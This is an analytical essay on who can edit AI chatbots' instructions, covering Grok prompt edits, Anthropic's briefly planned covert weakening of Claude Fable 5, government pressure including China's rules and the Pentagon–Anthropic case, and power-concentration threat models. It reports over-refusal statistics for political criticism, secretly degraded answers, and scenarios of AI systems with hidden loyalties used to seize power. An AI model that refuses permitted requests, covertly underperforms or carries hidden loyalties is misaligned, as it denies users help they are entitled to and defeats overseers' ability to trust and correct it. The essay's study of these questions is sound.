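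OpenAI publishes a long Model Spec, but the Future of Life Institute found no published system prompts for ChatGPT. The instructions for OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, are public, and in April 2026 they included an order not to mention goblins or raccoons unless relevant. Google does not publish Gemini's system prompts either, according to the institute, though it has published policy guidelines on what the Gemini app should avoid. xAI's prompts included some similar rules, such as an instruction that Grok not adopt Musk's opinions, but readers now have only an old version.

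The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants ChatGPT to handle politics, but it doesn't show whether someone added a line about one candidate to ChatGPT's prompt yesterday. Anthropic's archive might reveal such a line in the main Claude prompt, but not in the prompt of a chatbot that a government agency had built on Claude.

### Why a published prompt does not prove what is running

When a company publishes a prompt, it posts a copy of the one the model uses, which stays on the company's own computers. If somebody edits only the model's copy, the public copy stays the same. The company can also add text to the prompt for some users only, or change the filters or the model itself.

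An incomplete archive can mislead even a careful reader. Before xAI apologized, Willison's best guess was that the published lines about media bias and political incorrectness had caused the antisemitic posts. xAI then blamed other lines, which he could not have read.

Anthropic described another way to change a system when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety, the company disclosed that it would secretly make Fable less useful for some work on developing advanced AI. Requests about cybersecurity or biology could visibly move the user to a weaker model, but for this AI work Fable would keep giving answers, and they would be worse. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

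According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic could modify the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity while it ran, or retrain a small part of the model. None of these changes would have to appear in Anthropic's published prompt.

Asking an AI system for its prompt is not a reliable way to learn its instructions. In July 2025 a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of Grok, for its prompt and got only a message that Grok could not show it. Willison first reported this as secrecy, then learned that the page might have been failing to display the text. Another user did get a prompt from the system, but Willison decided there was no way to tell whether it was Grok 4 Heavy's own prompt or the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which the system could have found by searching the web.

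Publishing prompts still helps outsiders check a company's claims. Willison could show that xAI's archive was incomplete because he could compare it with xAI's explanation. But to confirm that a published prompt is the one in use, someone outside the company would need access to the running system.

### Checks inside the company

A company can require a second person to approve every edit. xAI had a review process in May 2025, but an employee bypassed it. Review works better when the software refuses to run any edit that only one person has approved, and when the review covers every route by which text reaches the model. Less than eight weeks after xAI promised stricter review, old instructions reached Grok through a change to other code. A reviewer could have approved that change without noticing that it restored the old instructions.

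A change log mainly helps after an edit has been made. In February xAI quickly worked out which employee had made the edit, presumably from such a log. Wharton recommends that companies keep earlier versions of their prompts and an audit trail, so that they can detect and reverse unauthorised edits. The log has to be stored where whoever makes the edit cannot alter it. CodeWall's agent could write to McKinsey's database, so it could have altered a log stored there.

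In May, xAI had promised a team to monitor Grok's answers for signs of trouble, but the old instructions still ran for 16 hours in July. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), xAI said that its staff noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July, and it thanked X's users for helping it to act quickly. Grok's July posts were also about as easy to recognise as bad answers can be. An instruction that made answers slightly kinder to one party would probably go unnoticed, because no single answer would look wrong.

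Staff can also refuse an improper order or report it. This protects the public best when an order needs many people's cooperation. But one willing person can edit a prompt, and a leader with access could do it personally. Staff must also recognize that the order is wrong. Anthropic described its secret limits on Fable 5 in an official document, so a fair number of employees presumably knew about them, and the company released the model anyway.

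Outside objections led Anthropic to change its policy. Researchers began to protest within hours of the release, and one critic called the policy "secret sabotage". The next day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. Users would see when a request went to an older model, and developers would get a reason for each refusal, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026). Anthropic also added a note dated 11 June to its *System Card* (2026), stating that an earlier version had described the original safeguards.

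These internal checks restrain a single employee far better than the leadership. Leaders can approve an edit themselves, decide who reads the log and choose what the monitoring team looks for. In the Fable case, the secrecy was company policy, so there was no rogue employee for a reviewer to stop.

### Whether secret edits come to light

Grok's history gives some reason for optimism. Users found the February line within days of Grok 3's release and the effects of the May edit within hours, and xAI reversed both changes. Millions of people use these systems, and some enjoy exposing companies, so anyone who plans to slant a popular chatbot has to consider that users may notice.

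But people can count only the edits they notice, and Grok's were unusually easy to spot. In February, users could read the prompt. In May, Grok was replying in public, so thousands of people could see the same strange answers and compare them. Someone who gets a slanted answer in a private chat can't see other people's answers to compare it with. Platformer argued that the May edit failed because its results were so irrelevant to the questions, and expected later edits to be subtler and more personal.

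Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI's model writes, stopped reviewing proposed edits in April 2026 without announcing it. The change took months to become widely known. DiResta and Robertson (2026) described it that August in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April*.

The limits on Fable 5 might have stayed secret much longer if Anthropic had not disclosed them. They would have affected 0.03% of requests, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had only about a one in four chance of including an affected request. Anyone examining the sample would then have had to distinguish a deliberately limited answer from an ordinary poor one.

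None of this shows that hidden political edits are common. A company that slants its chatbot risks a leak by its own staff, and a slant too slight to notice in any one answer may persuade few people. The Grok incidents give a minimum number of bad edits, but how many others went unnoticed is unknown. Even when people notice a change, they may not be able to find its cause. Reporters saw America.gov's answers about the 2020 election change within hours but could not find out whether anyone had edited its instructions.

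## How governments influence what privately built AI systems say

A government can change the answers of a private company's AI system by getting the company to do it, rather than by editing the instructions itself. It has four main ways to do this, and they leave very different public traces.

- Laws can require or forbid certain content. Their text is public, but the filters and training that companies use to comply mostly are not.
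- Public contracts can set conditions on the systems that agencies buy. Standard clauses are usually public, while the information a seller hands over normally stays in the agency's files.
- Officials can ask for a change informally, in a letter, a call or a meeting. Outsiders learn of it only if one side publishes the request or somebody leaks it.
- Officials can threaten a company's business, for example by shutting it out of government work. A private threat leaves as little trace as a private request. A threat meant to warn other companies has to be public, though, and if the company sues, the court file can reveal a good deal more.

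In practice the four overlap. An official who controls a large contract may only need to ask.

### China's rules on content

China directly regulates what AI systems say. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies must uphold "core socialist values", and their systems must not generate content that, among other things, incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. The same list bans promoting terrorism and ethnic hatred, which many democracies also restrict. A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. A company that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model (for example, by further training) and report it to the authorities.

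A technical standard from February 2024 set tests for these duties. Each company must have at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The company must also have at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. This second set has to cover China's political system and history, so a company can't comply just by making its model avoid politics.

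Anyone can read these thresholds, but companies write their own questions and do not have to publish them. So a user in Shanghai can know that the state restricts answers, and roughly on which subjects, but cannot tell whether a particular refusal comes from the law or from a company's extra caution. Extra caution is likely, because a banned answer can harm a company far more than an unnecessary refusal.

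### Refusals in countries without such laws

These rules don't apply to an Australian using an American model, but the model might still refuse more often to criticise governments that punish criticism at home. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a test of this. Meta created and funds the Board to review Meta's content decisions, and one of the models tested was Meta's.

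In March 2026 the Board put seven requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether to support a leader, and two for text justifying or depicting violence. The targets were leaders and institutions in five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The Board repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 answers.

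The models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. Some of the models accounted for most of the gap.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
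| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Board found no such gap for the other requests. Models refused 41% of the opinion questions for both groups and more than 90% of the requests about violence.

The Board says it cannot tell what caused the pattern, which could come from training data, general safety training or deliberate restrictions. Some of its results count against a simple story of governments giving orders. Google made both Gemini models, yet one refused 30% of requests about restrictive places and the other none, so a single company policy does not explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, which has strong protection for free speech, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. (For several other models, the study's figures on Taiwan contradict its main results, apparently because some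 rows carry the wrong names.)

The opinions also seem more cautious than pro-government. Models that gave an opinion were less likely to recommend protesting against restrictive governments, often because of the danger, but also less likely to recommend supporting them.

The models' explanations don't establish why they refused. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a flyer against Turkey's president, saying it made none about any political figure, but it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

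The Board used developer interfaces, turned off the cloud companies' extra filters and asked only in English, so the results may not match what people see in the apps. Companies have since released newer models. Still, the test shows that a user far from Thailand can get less help criticising its king than Britain's, without being able to find out why.

### The US order on "woke AI"

The United States has mainly used its power as a buyer. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see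 them. The order's main example of such an ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion.

Read literally, the exception for judgments that users can see would let a company sell the government a model with a political slant, as long as the company disclosed the slant. The order names the system prompt as one document a company could disclose for this purpose.

The White House budget office turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request four things from every vendor:

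- its acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test results
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

System prompts appear only on a longer, optional list for agencies that decide they need more information. An agency can also ask what the vendor's filters block, how the model did in bias tests, and whether the vendor changed anything to comply with the rules of a government other than the US federal government. The memo suggests that chatbots open to the public may call for this extra information. An agency could learn that a vendor had adjusted its model for China or California, but the list doesn't include changes that federal officials requested.

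The memo exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. It also exempts models under a free open-source licence and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. Under the memo, agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

A critique in Lawfare objected that vendors assess themselves and that existing contracts get a "free pass". The second complaint is a little harsh, since agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. The first is fairer, because a vendor that chooses its own bias tests can choose ones its model passes.

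The memo does not entitle the public to see any of the vendors' disclosures. The disclosures also cover only the vendors' work, so they would not reveal a prompt that an agency wrote for its own chatbot, such as America.gov.

The order is narrower than China's rules. It covers only what the government buys, lists no forbidden subjects and lets companies sell other versions to everyone else. But both rely on broad terms that officials interpret. Agencies should make the requirements a condition of payment so that they can end the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. The order makes that vendor pay for removing its system. A company unsure whether an answer counts as "ideological" has an incentive to guess what the current administration would think.

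### Contract clauses since the order

The General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a standard AI clause for its contracts on 6 March 2026. *AI for Government* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the clause would have overridden the sellers' own terms and let the government use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". After companies asked for more time, GSA extended the comment period and left the clause out of its next contract update, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

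GSA's second draft, in June, dropped that broad licence. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the draft also let contractors withhold trade secrets from the documents they provide, and required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix problems before terminating a contract for cause. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, filed its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026).

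The rules in force are the order, the memo and the agencies' own purchasing policies, such as the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter* (2026), which agencies had to update by 11 March 2026. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise. Separately, in January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered Pentagon officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

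### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Hegseth's rule escalated a dispute with Anthropic. The military had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

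According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree on 24 February. If it did not, he would declare the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. In early March, the government formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so the company had to challenge the designation in two courts.

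The government argued that a company that keeps shaping a model can also make it fail. Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, warned in a memo of "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that Anthropic might disable or alter during an operation. The government pointed out that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues more broadly that the military cannot be sure an essential tool will work if its supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

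Anthropic replied that the two restrictions existed only in the contract. Once the department has a model, Anthropic can't see the questions, alter the model or switch it off. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new version before it goes into use. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company did not object to the operation, and had offered to help the department switch suppliers.

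Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The law at issue concerns sabotage by "an adversary", and by then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. She also thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with its stated fears. It had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a danger, and on 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

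On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 the other way in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), applying the second law, which covers manipulation by "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that he answered Anthropic's point about deployed models by saying that the department will need new versions, which Anthropic will train, and cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". The majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of Anthropic's views on regulation.

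In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the law as aimed at covert sabotage, which she distinguished from restrictions that a company states openly and enforces honestly. She argued that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the department's terms or risk a designation. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry group CCIA, similarly warned that the law could become a way to coerce contractors.

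The courts were interpreting different definitions of risk, so both rulings can stand, but they disagree about why the government acted. The majority is right that tests of today's Claude reveal little about next year's, but that is true of any company's models. Anthropic differed from other companies in refusing to accept a contract term, and the usual response to such a refusal is to buy from somebody else. The government responds that contractors also use Claude in their work for the department, so ending its own contract would not have removed the risk.

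Lin's ruling set aside the first designation, but the second remains in force. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

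Ordinary users could make a complaint similar to the Pentagon's, since they too rely on a system whose next version somebody else will shape. But unlike the woman asking about her heating allowance, the Pentagon can test each version and reject it.

### Informal requests

Governments sometimes apply informal pressure in public. In February 2024 an Indian user posted Gemini's reply to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. According to the reply, some experts had described his policies as fascist. India's deputy minister for information technology publicly called the reply a violation of Indian law, and Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem. In March the ministry told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable models to the public, but it dropped the demand within two weeks.

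In 2026, the Oversight Board sent freedom-of-information requests to 16 government bodies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain to find less visible contacts between governments and AI companies. The Board asked whether each body had sought users' prompts or models' replies from AI companies, or had asked companies to make models produce or avoid particular information or opinions. It also asked for the legal basis and for examples. Asare-Kyei (2026), a Board member, describes the results in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*.

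None of the 16 supplied the information.

- Twelve replied that they had no such information or no relevant policy. These were all six bodies in Brazil, the one in Germany, three Indian ministries, and Britain's Home Office and its communications regulator, Ofcom.
- DSIT, Britain's technology department, said that answering would exceed the legal cost limit, and did not reply when the Board narrowed its request.
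- London's Metropolitan Police said it had no relevant policy. On the other questions it would neither confirm nor deny holding information, and cited national security and criminal investigations, among other grounds.
- India's Election Commission cited commercial confidence, trade secrets and intellectual property, and refused again on appeal.
- South Africa's communications department gave no formal response.

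An agency's reply that it has no records is some evidence that it made no formal requests, but little evidence against phone calls or requests from another office. An agency without a policy on such requests may still make them. India's information technology ministry was among the twelve, although its deputy minister had publicly criticised Gemini two years earlier. Its reply could still be accurate, because a minister can complain on social media without leaving a request in the ministry's files.

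The refusals are not evidence of secret pressure either. Police forces decline to confirm or deny so that the reply doesn't reveal whether they hold the information. The cost limit for a British ministry corresponds to about 24 hours of staff time, and a search of ordinary correspondence with AI companies could exceed it. The Election Commission's reply more strongly suggests that documents exist, because it cited trade secrets as a reason to withhold them, but an agency can cite an exemption without searching first.

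Company records would help to check such replies. Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government requests for user data they receive and how many they comply with. OpenAI also publishes its policy on requests to remove or restrict content. According to Asare-Kyei, the companies' reports contain almost nothing about what governments ask for. Google has long published summaries of requests to remove results from its search engine. If AI companies listed each request to change a model's answers, outsiders could compare the list with what the agencies say.

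### Whether governments should have this influence

Supporters of state influence can point out that if elected officials don't decide how a model handles politics, a company's staff or owner will. Voters can remove a government, but they had no say when xAI told Grok to assume that the media were biased. A government that buys a system also needs to be able to specify what it wants, as any customer does.

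Consumer protection is another reason for governments to intervene. A company that advertises neutral answers but secretly slants them deceives its customers, who can't easily switch to a better product because they can't see the slant. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has raised concerns about ideologically distorted answers, but AEI's *Chilling Political Dissent* notes that all but one of the commission's examples are hypothetical.

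People ask chatbots about the government itself, so officials who decide what counts as neutral have a stake in the answers. Winning an election hardly gives a party the right to shape what voters learn about it before the next one. The effects can also reach people outside the government's authority. Keeping two versions of a model costs more than keeping one, so a company might give all its customers the version that its largest government customer prefers.

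American courts offer some protection against government pressure if a company or user can prove what happened. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing views the officials dislike. Weeks later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it ruled that people who said federal officials had pressed social media companies to remove posts lacked standing to sue, because they had not linked past or likely future removals closely enough to the officials. Someone who gets a slanted answer from a chatbot would have even less evidence, since a person whose post is removed can at least see that it is gone.

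The argument from democracy supports published rules much better than private requests, because voters never hear about the requests. Consumer protection gives more support to rules against false advertising or wrong voting dates, which a court can check, than to a general duty of neutrality. The US order falls between published rules and private requests, since anyone can read its principles but only the agencies see how vendors claim to meet them.

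## Whether control over instructions amounts to concentrated power

Power is concentrated when a few people can shape many others' information, entitlements or legal outcomes and hardly anyone else can check them. The argument that authority to edit AI systems' instructions concentrates power in this way has five premises and a conclusion.

1. A few models serve many institutions.
2. Standing instructions shape what those models do.
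3. A change to the instructions is cheap, takes effect at once and applies to every user alike.
4. The change needs no cooperation from officials who might refuse or leak.
5. Outsiders cannot verify what the instructions are.
6. The people with edit authority therefore hold power without a matching check.

The conclusion follows for a system only if all five premises are true of it. Showing that one system uses a popular model and another has a secret prompt is not enough.

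### How few models there are

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of bottlenecks in the AI supply chain, notes that the US merger guidelines of 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The previous threshold was 2,500.

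A market's concentration score depends on whether one counts services, models or data centres. Suppose five chatbot services have 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10% of a market. The three smallest run on the largest one's model, the second-largest runs on a different model, and both models run in the same company's data centres.

| What one counts | Shares | Herfindahl index | Equal-sized firms that would give the same index |
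|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 40, 25, 15, 10, 10% | 2,650 | 3.8 |
| Models | 75, 25% | 6,250 | 1.6 |
| Cloud companies | 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

Users see five names in every case. The number of services matters if the concern is a line in a system prompt, because each service's operator writes its own prompt. The number of models matters if the concern is training, and the number of cloud companies matters if the concern is that a supplier might cut everyone off.

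The market for running language models has quickly become less concentrated. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) reports that its Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while the Chinese company DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% within 18 months. Du calls the market "moderately concentrated", which is correct under the old threshold of 2,500 for high concentration, but the current threshold is 1,800. The four largest firms still have 81% of the market.

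Market shares also leave out who depends on whom. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had the most links. US federal agencies and the US military were among the organisations furthest downstream, meaning they mostly receive AI products and seldom supply them. Some dependence is indirect and easy to miss. IBM rents OpenAI's models when its clients' applications need a larger model, so a client of IBM may rely on OpenAI without dealing with it.

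The map counts reported relationships, so a small pilot can count as much as a huge contract. The search also started from 36 model companies, which makes those companies look more central than they otherwise might. The data are even poorer for models that anyone can download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) measures their popularity by downloads, but reports that outdated software produces many of these automatically, without anyone using the model.

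Nobody outside government can calculate the index for public services. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, notes that the details of government AI contracts are often secret. The premise that a few models serve many institutions is therefore well supported for the market as a whole but only plausible for benefits offices and courts.

### Fast edits and shared edits

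The persuasion experiments and the July 2025 edits to Grok showed that standing instructions shape answers. Their influence has limits, since no prompt Posner and Saran tried made a model judge cases as human judges did. But models easily follow the instructions that would do most harm in a public service, such as to leave out an exception or decline a subject.

Even when a few models serve many institutions, a change that is easy, immediate and uniform usually reaches only one service. If ten agencies each run a chatbot on the same model, an engineer at one agency can rewrite its prompt in a minute, but this affects only that agency's users. The provider can affect all ten by retraining the model, but that is slow, and each agency can test the new version before it switches. Lu and colleagues add that a government can pay for a dedicated copy of a model, whose version does not change unexpectedly.

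There are two kinds of exception, and they are where the argument is strongest.

One way control over instructions can concentrate power is through a single service with an enormous number of users. People use ChatGPT directly, so an edit to its prompt reaches them without another institution passing it on. America.gov could reach the same position for federal services.

The other exception is an instruction that the provider adds to every customer's system, which is both quick to change and shared by all customers. OpenAI apparently did this with GPT-5, and Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 could have worked partly this way.

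Uniformity matters less than the argument suggests, because people more easily notice an edit that gives everyone the same bad answer, as they did with the edits to Grok's instructions. Someone who can apply an instruction only to claimants over 70, or to 5% of conversations, has more power than someone who must apply it to everyone.

### Officials who might refuse

In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate burglary. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line carried out the order. The public heard about the refusals the same evening, and Nixon resigned less than ten months later.

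In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone seizing power has so far needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and engineers, and that AI systems could do these people's work. They describe three ways this could help a small group seize power. Leaders could deploy AI systems openly loyal to them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve everyone. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves.

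The argument about coups concerns AI systems that could run much of an army or a government. No such coup has happened, and nobody could seize a country with a benefits chatbot. But the point that AI reduces the need for human cooperation also applies to smaller abuses. Suppose an agency wants its 3,000 clerks to stop telling claimants about an exception, and each clerk has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the instruction. The chance that at least one does is about 95%. If the agency uses a chatbot instead and five people know about the edit, each with the same chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 0.5%.

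The calculation treats each person's decision as independent, which overstates the protection a large staff of clerks provides. Many officials knew what was wrong with Robodebt, and it still ran for years. A large staff makes exposure more likely but not certain, and a group of five could still expose an edit, because the people closest to it understand it best and can prove what happened.

The premise is therefore true of a prompt edit that one or two people can make. It is much less true of retraining, which involves more staff, or of a policy change that managers discuss in meetings.

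### What outsiders can verify

In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft of March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues describe a threat that they call "unauditable authority" and attribute to three causes.

- An AI system's explanation of its answer may not match how it produced the answer, and there is no reliable way to cross-examine it.
- A system can make millions of decisions, too many for appeals and case-by-case review.
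- Trade secrets and contracts keep inspectors away from the records, even where they have the tools to examine them.

Only the last of these is mainly about secrecy. The first would remain even if a company published everything, because readers cannot tell from a published prompt why the model gave a certain answer.

The volume of decisions is a problem for individual appeals more than for audits. Auditors can check a sample of decisions, as financial auditors do with invoices. A random sample of a few hundred gives about the same precision whether a system made ten thousand decisions or ten million, provided that somebody independent can draw the sample.

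"Cannot verify" is also too strong a claim about people who can ask the system questions. Suppose an edit raises the share of answers that leave out an exception from 10% to 12%. By the usual statistical standards, a tester would need to ask about 3,800 questions before the edit and as many afterwards to have a good chance of detecting the change. The nonprofit that tested chatbots on the midterm elections collected about twenty times as many answers. However, the tester has to choose the right questions and start before the edit.

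Outsiders can detect many changes if they are already looking, but they can rarely establish the cause, as with America.gov's refusals. This is still a serious gap, because most penalties depend on showing intent.

### When many institutions make the same mistake

Research on shared models gives some idea of how widely one model's errors can spread. Suppose three agencies each wrongly reject one in ten eligible applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will reject one eligible applicant in a thousand. If they all use the same model in the same way, all three will reject one in ten, although no agency has become less accurate.

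*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the main work on this problem, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that sharing a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off than separate, less consistent methods would. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to measure how often different systems fail the same people, and linked these failures to shared components.

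Using different companies' models may not be enough to prevent this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make similar mistakes, and so did larger, more accurate models, even those from different companies.

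The 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how often unrelated models would agree. With four options, two models that picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. But if one wrong answer is much more tempting than the others, even unrelated models will often choose it. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim that models agree too much depends on such a baseline, and on which models and questions the researchers include.

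The research supports the premise about reach, and it suggests that someone who switches chatbots may get the same wrong answer. But shared errors are not evidence that anybody controls several models at once, since an edit to Gemini does not change ChatGPT, however similar their mistakes are.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* also describes work by Emily Black and colleagues, who point out that several models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people. Someone who controls the choice between two equally accurate versions of a benefits system could pick the one whose mistakes fall on a group they dislike, and a test of overall accuracy would not reveal this.

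### Power that nobody planned

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could concentrate power even if nobody misused a prompt. It starts from the point that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on them. States need taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and companies need employees and customers. These needs give people influence even between elections. If AI does more of the work, institutions need people less, and people's interests count for less.

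On this account, the process also reinforces itself. Companies that replace workers with AI gain money, which they can use to influence laws and public opinion, making it easier to replace more workers. This can happen without anyone wanting the outcome, because officials who refuse to automate lose out to those who agree to it.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues make a similar argument under the heading "power concentration" and compare AI's effect to that of oil wealth. States funded by oil rather than broad taxes tend to be less accountable to their citizens because they have less reason to bargain with them. In the past, people who lost influence in one area could often exert it in another, for example by striking when they could not vote. The draft warns that AI could weaken people's position in the economy, politics, public debate and the military at the same time.

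If these accounts are right, the argument about edit authority covers only part of the problem. An agency could publish all its prompts, allow weekly audits and still stop caring what claimants think, because it no longer needs them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that gradual disempowerment includes only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that people notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and that many past trends have reversed for this reason. Anthropic's reversal over Fable 5 within about a day of the first protests is a small example. But that was a visible policy that one company could easily change. Restoring a helpline whose staff had left five years earlier would be much harder. The public's limited use of chatbots for news and the alternatives to government chatbots suggest that the process Kulveit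 and colleagues fear is at an early stage, if it has begun.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, focuses on companies in its report *Artificial Power* (2025). It argues that a few firms control the computing power, the data and the routes to customers, and that organisations deploying AI also gain power over people who cannot see how a system judged them or contest the result. Yet it calls the industry's power "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption", because the companies were losing large sums and depended on investors.

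These claims are more compatible than they first appear. A fall in share prices could ruin a provider without helping a claimant much, because her benefits office would keep its power over her whichever company supplied the software.

A government can also lose authority to a company by buying its model, even if the company makes no threats or secret edits. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this "normative centralization". Along with the model, the government gets the developer's view of which requests are acceptable and which framings are fair. It can usually change much of this through its own prompt or further training, so the developer's defaults matter most to governments without the staff to do so.

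*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some advanced AI systems as centres of power in their own right, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It argues that these systems already influence decisions in ways that no single person fully controls, but does not claim that they are conscious or should have rights. The argument is true of training, whose results often surprise the developers. It is less useful for describing the systems in public services today, because each has a deployer who can edit it or switch it off. Calling the system powerful could make it easier for that deployer to avoid blame.

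### Competition, leaving and disobedient models

Competition weakens the premise that a few models serve many institutions. According to Du's figures, the market leader lost almost half its share in three years, and prices for comparable models fell steeply. If a provider slanted its model and got caught, rivals would be ready to take its customers.

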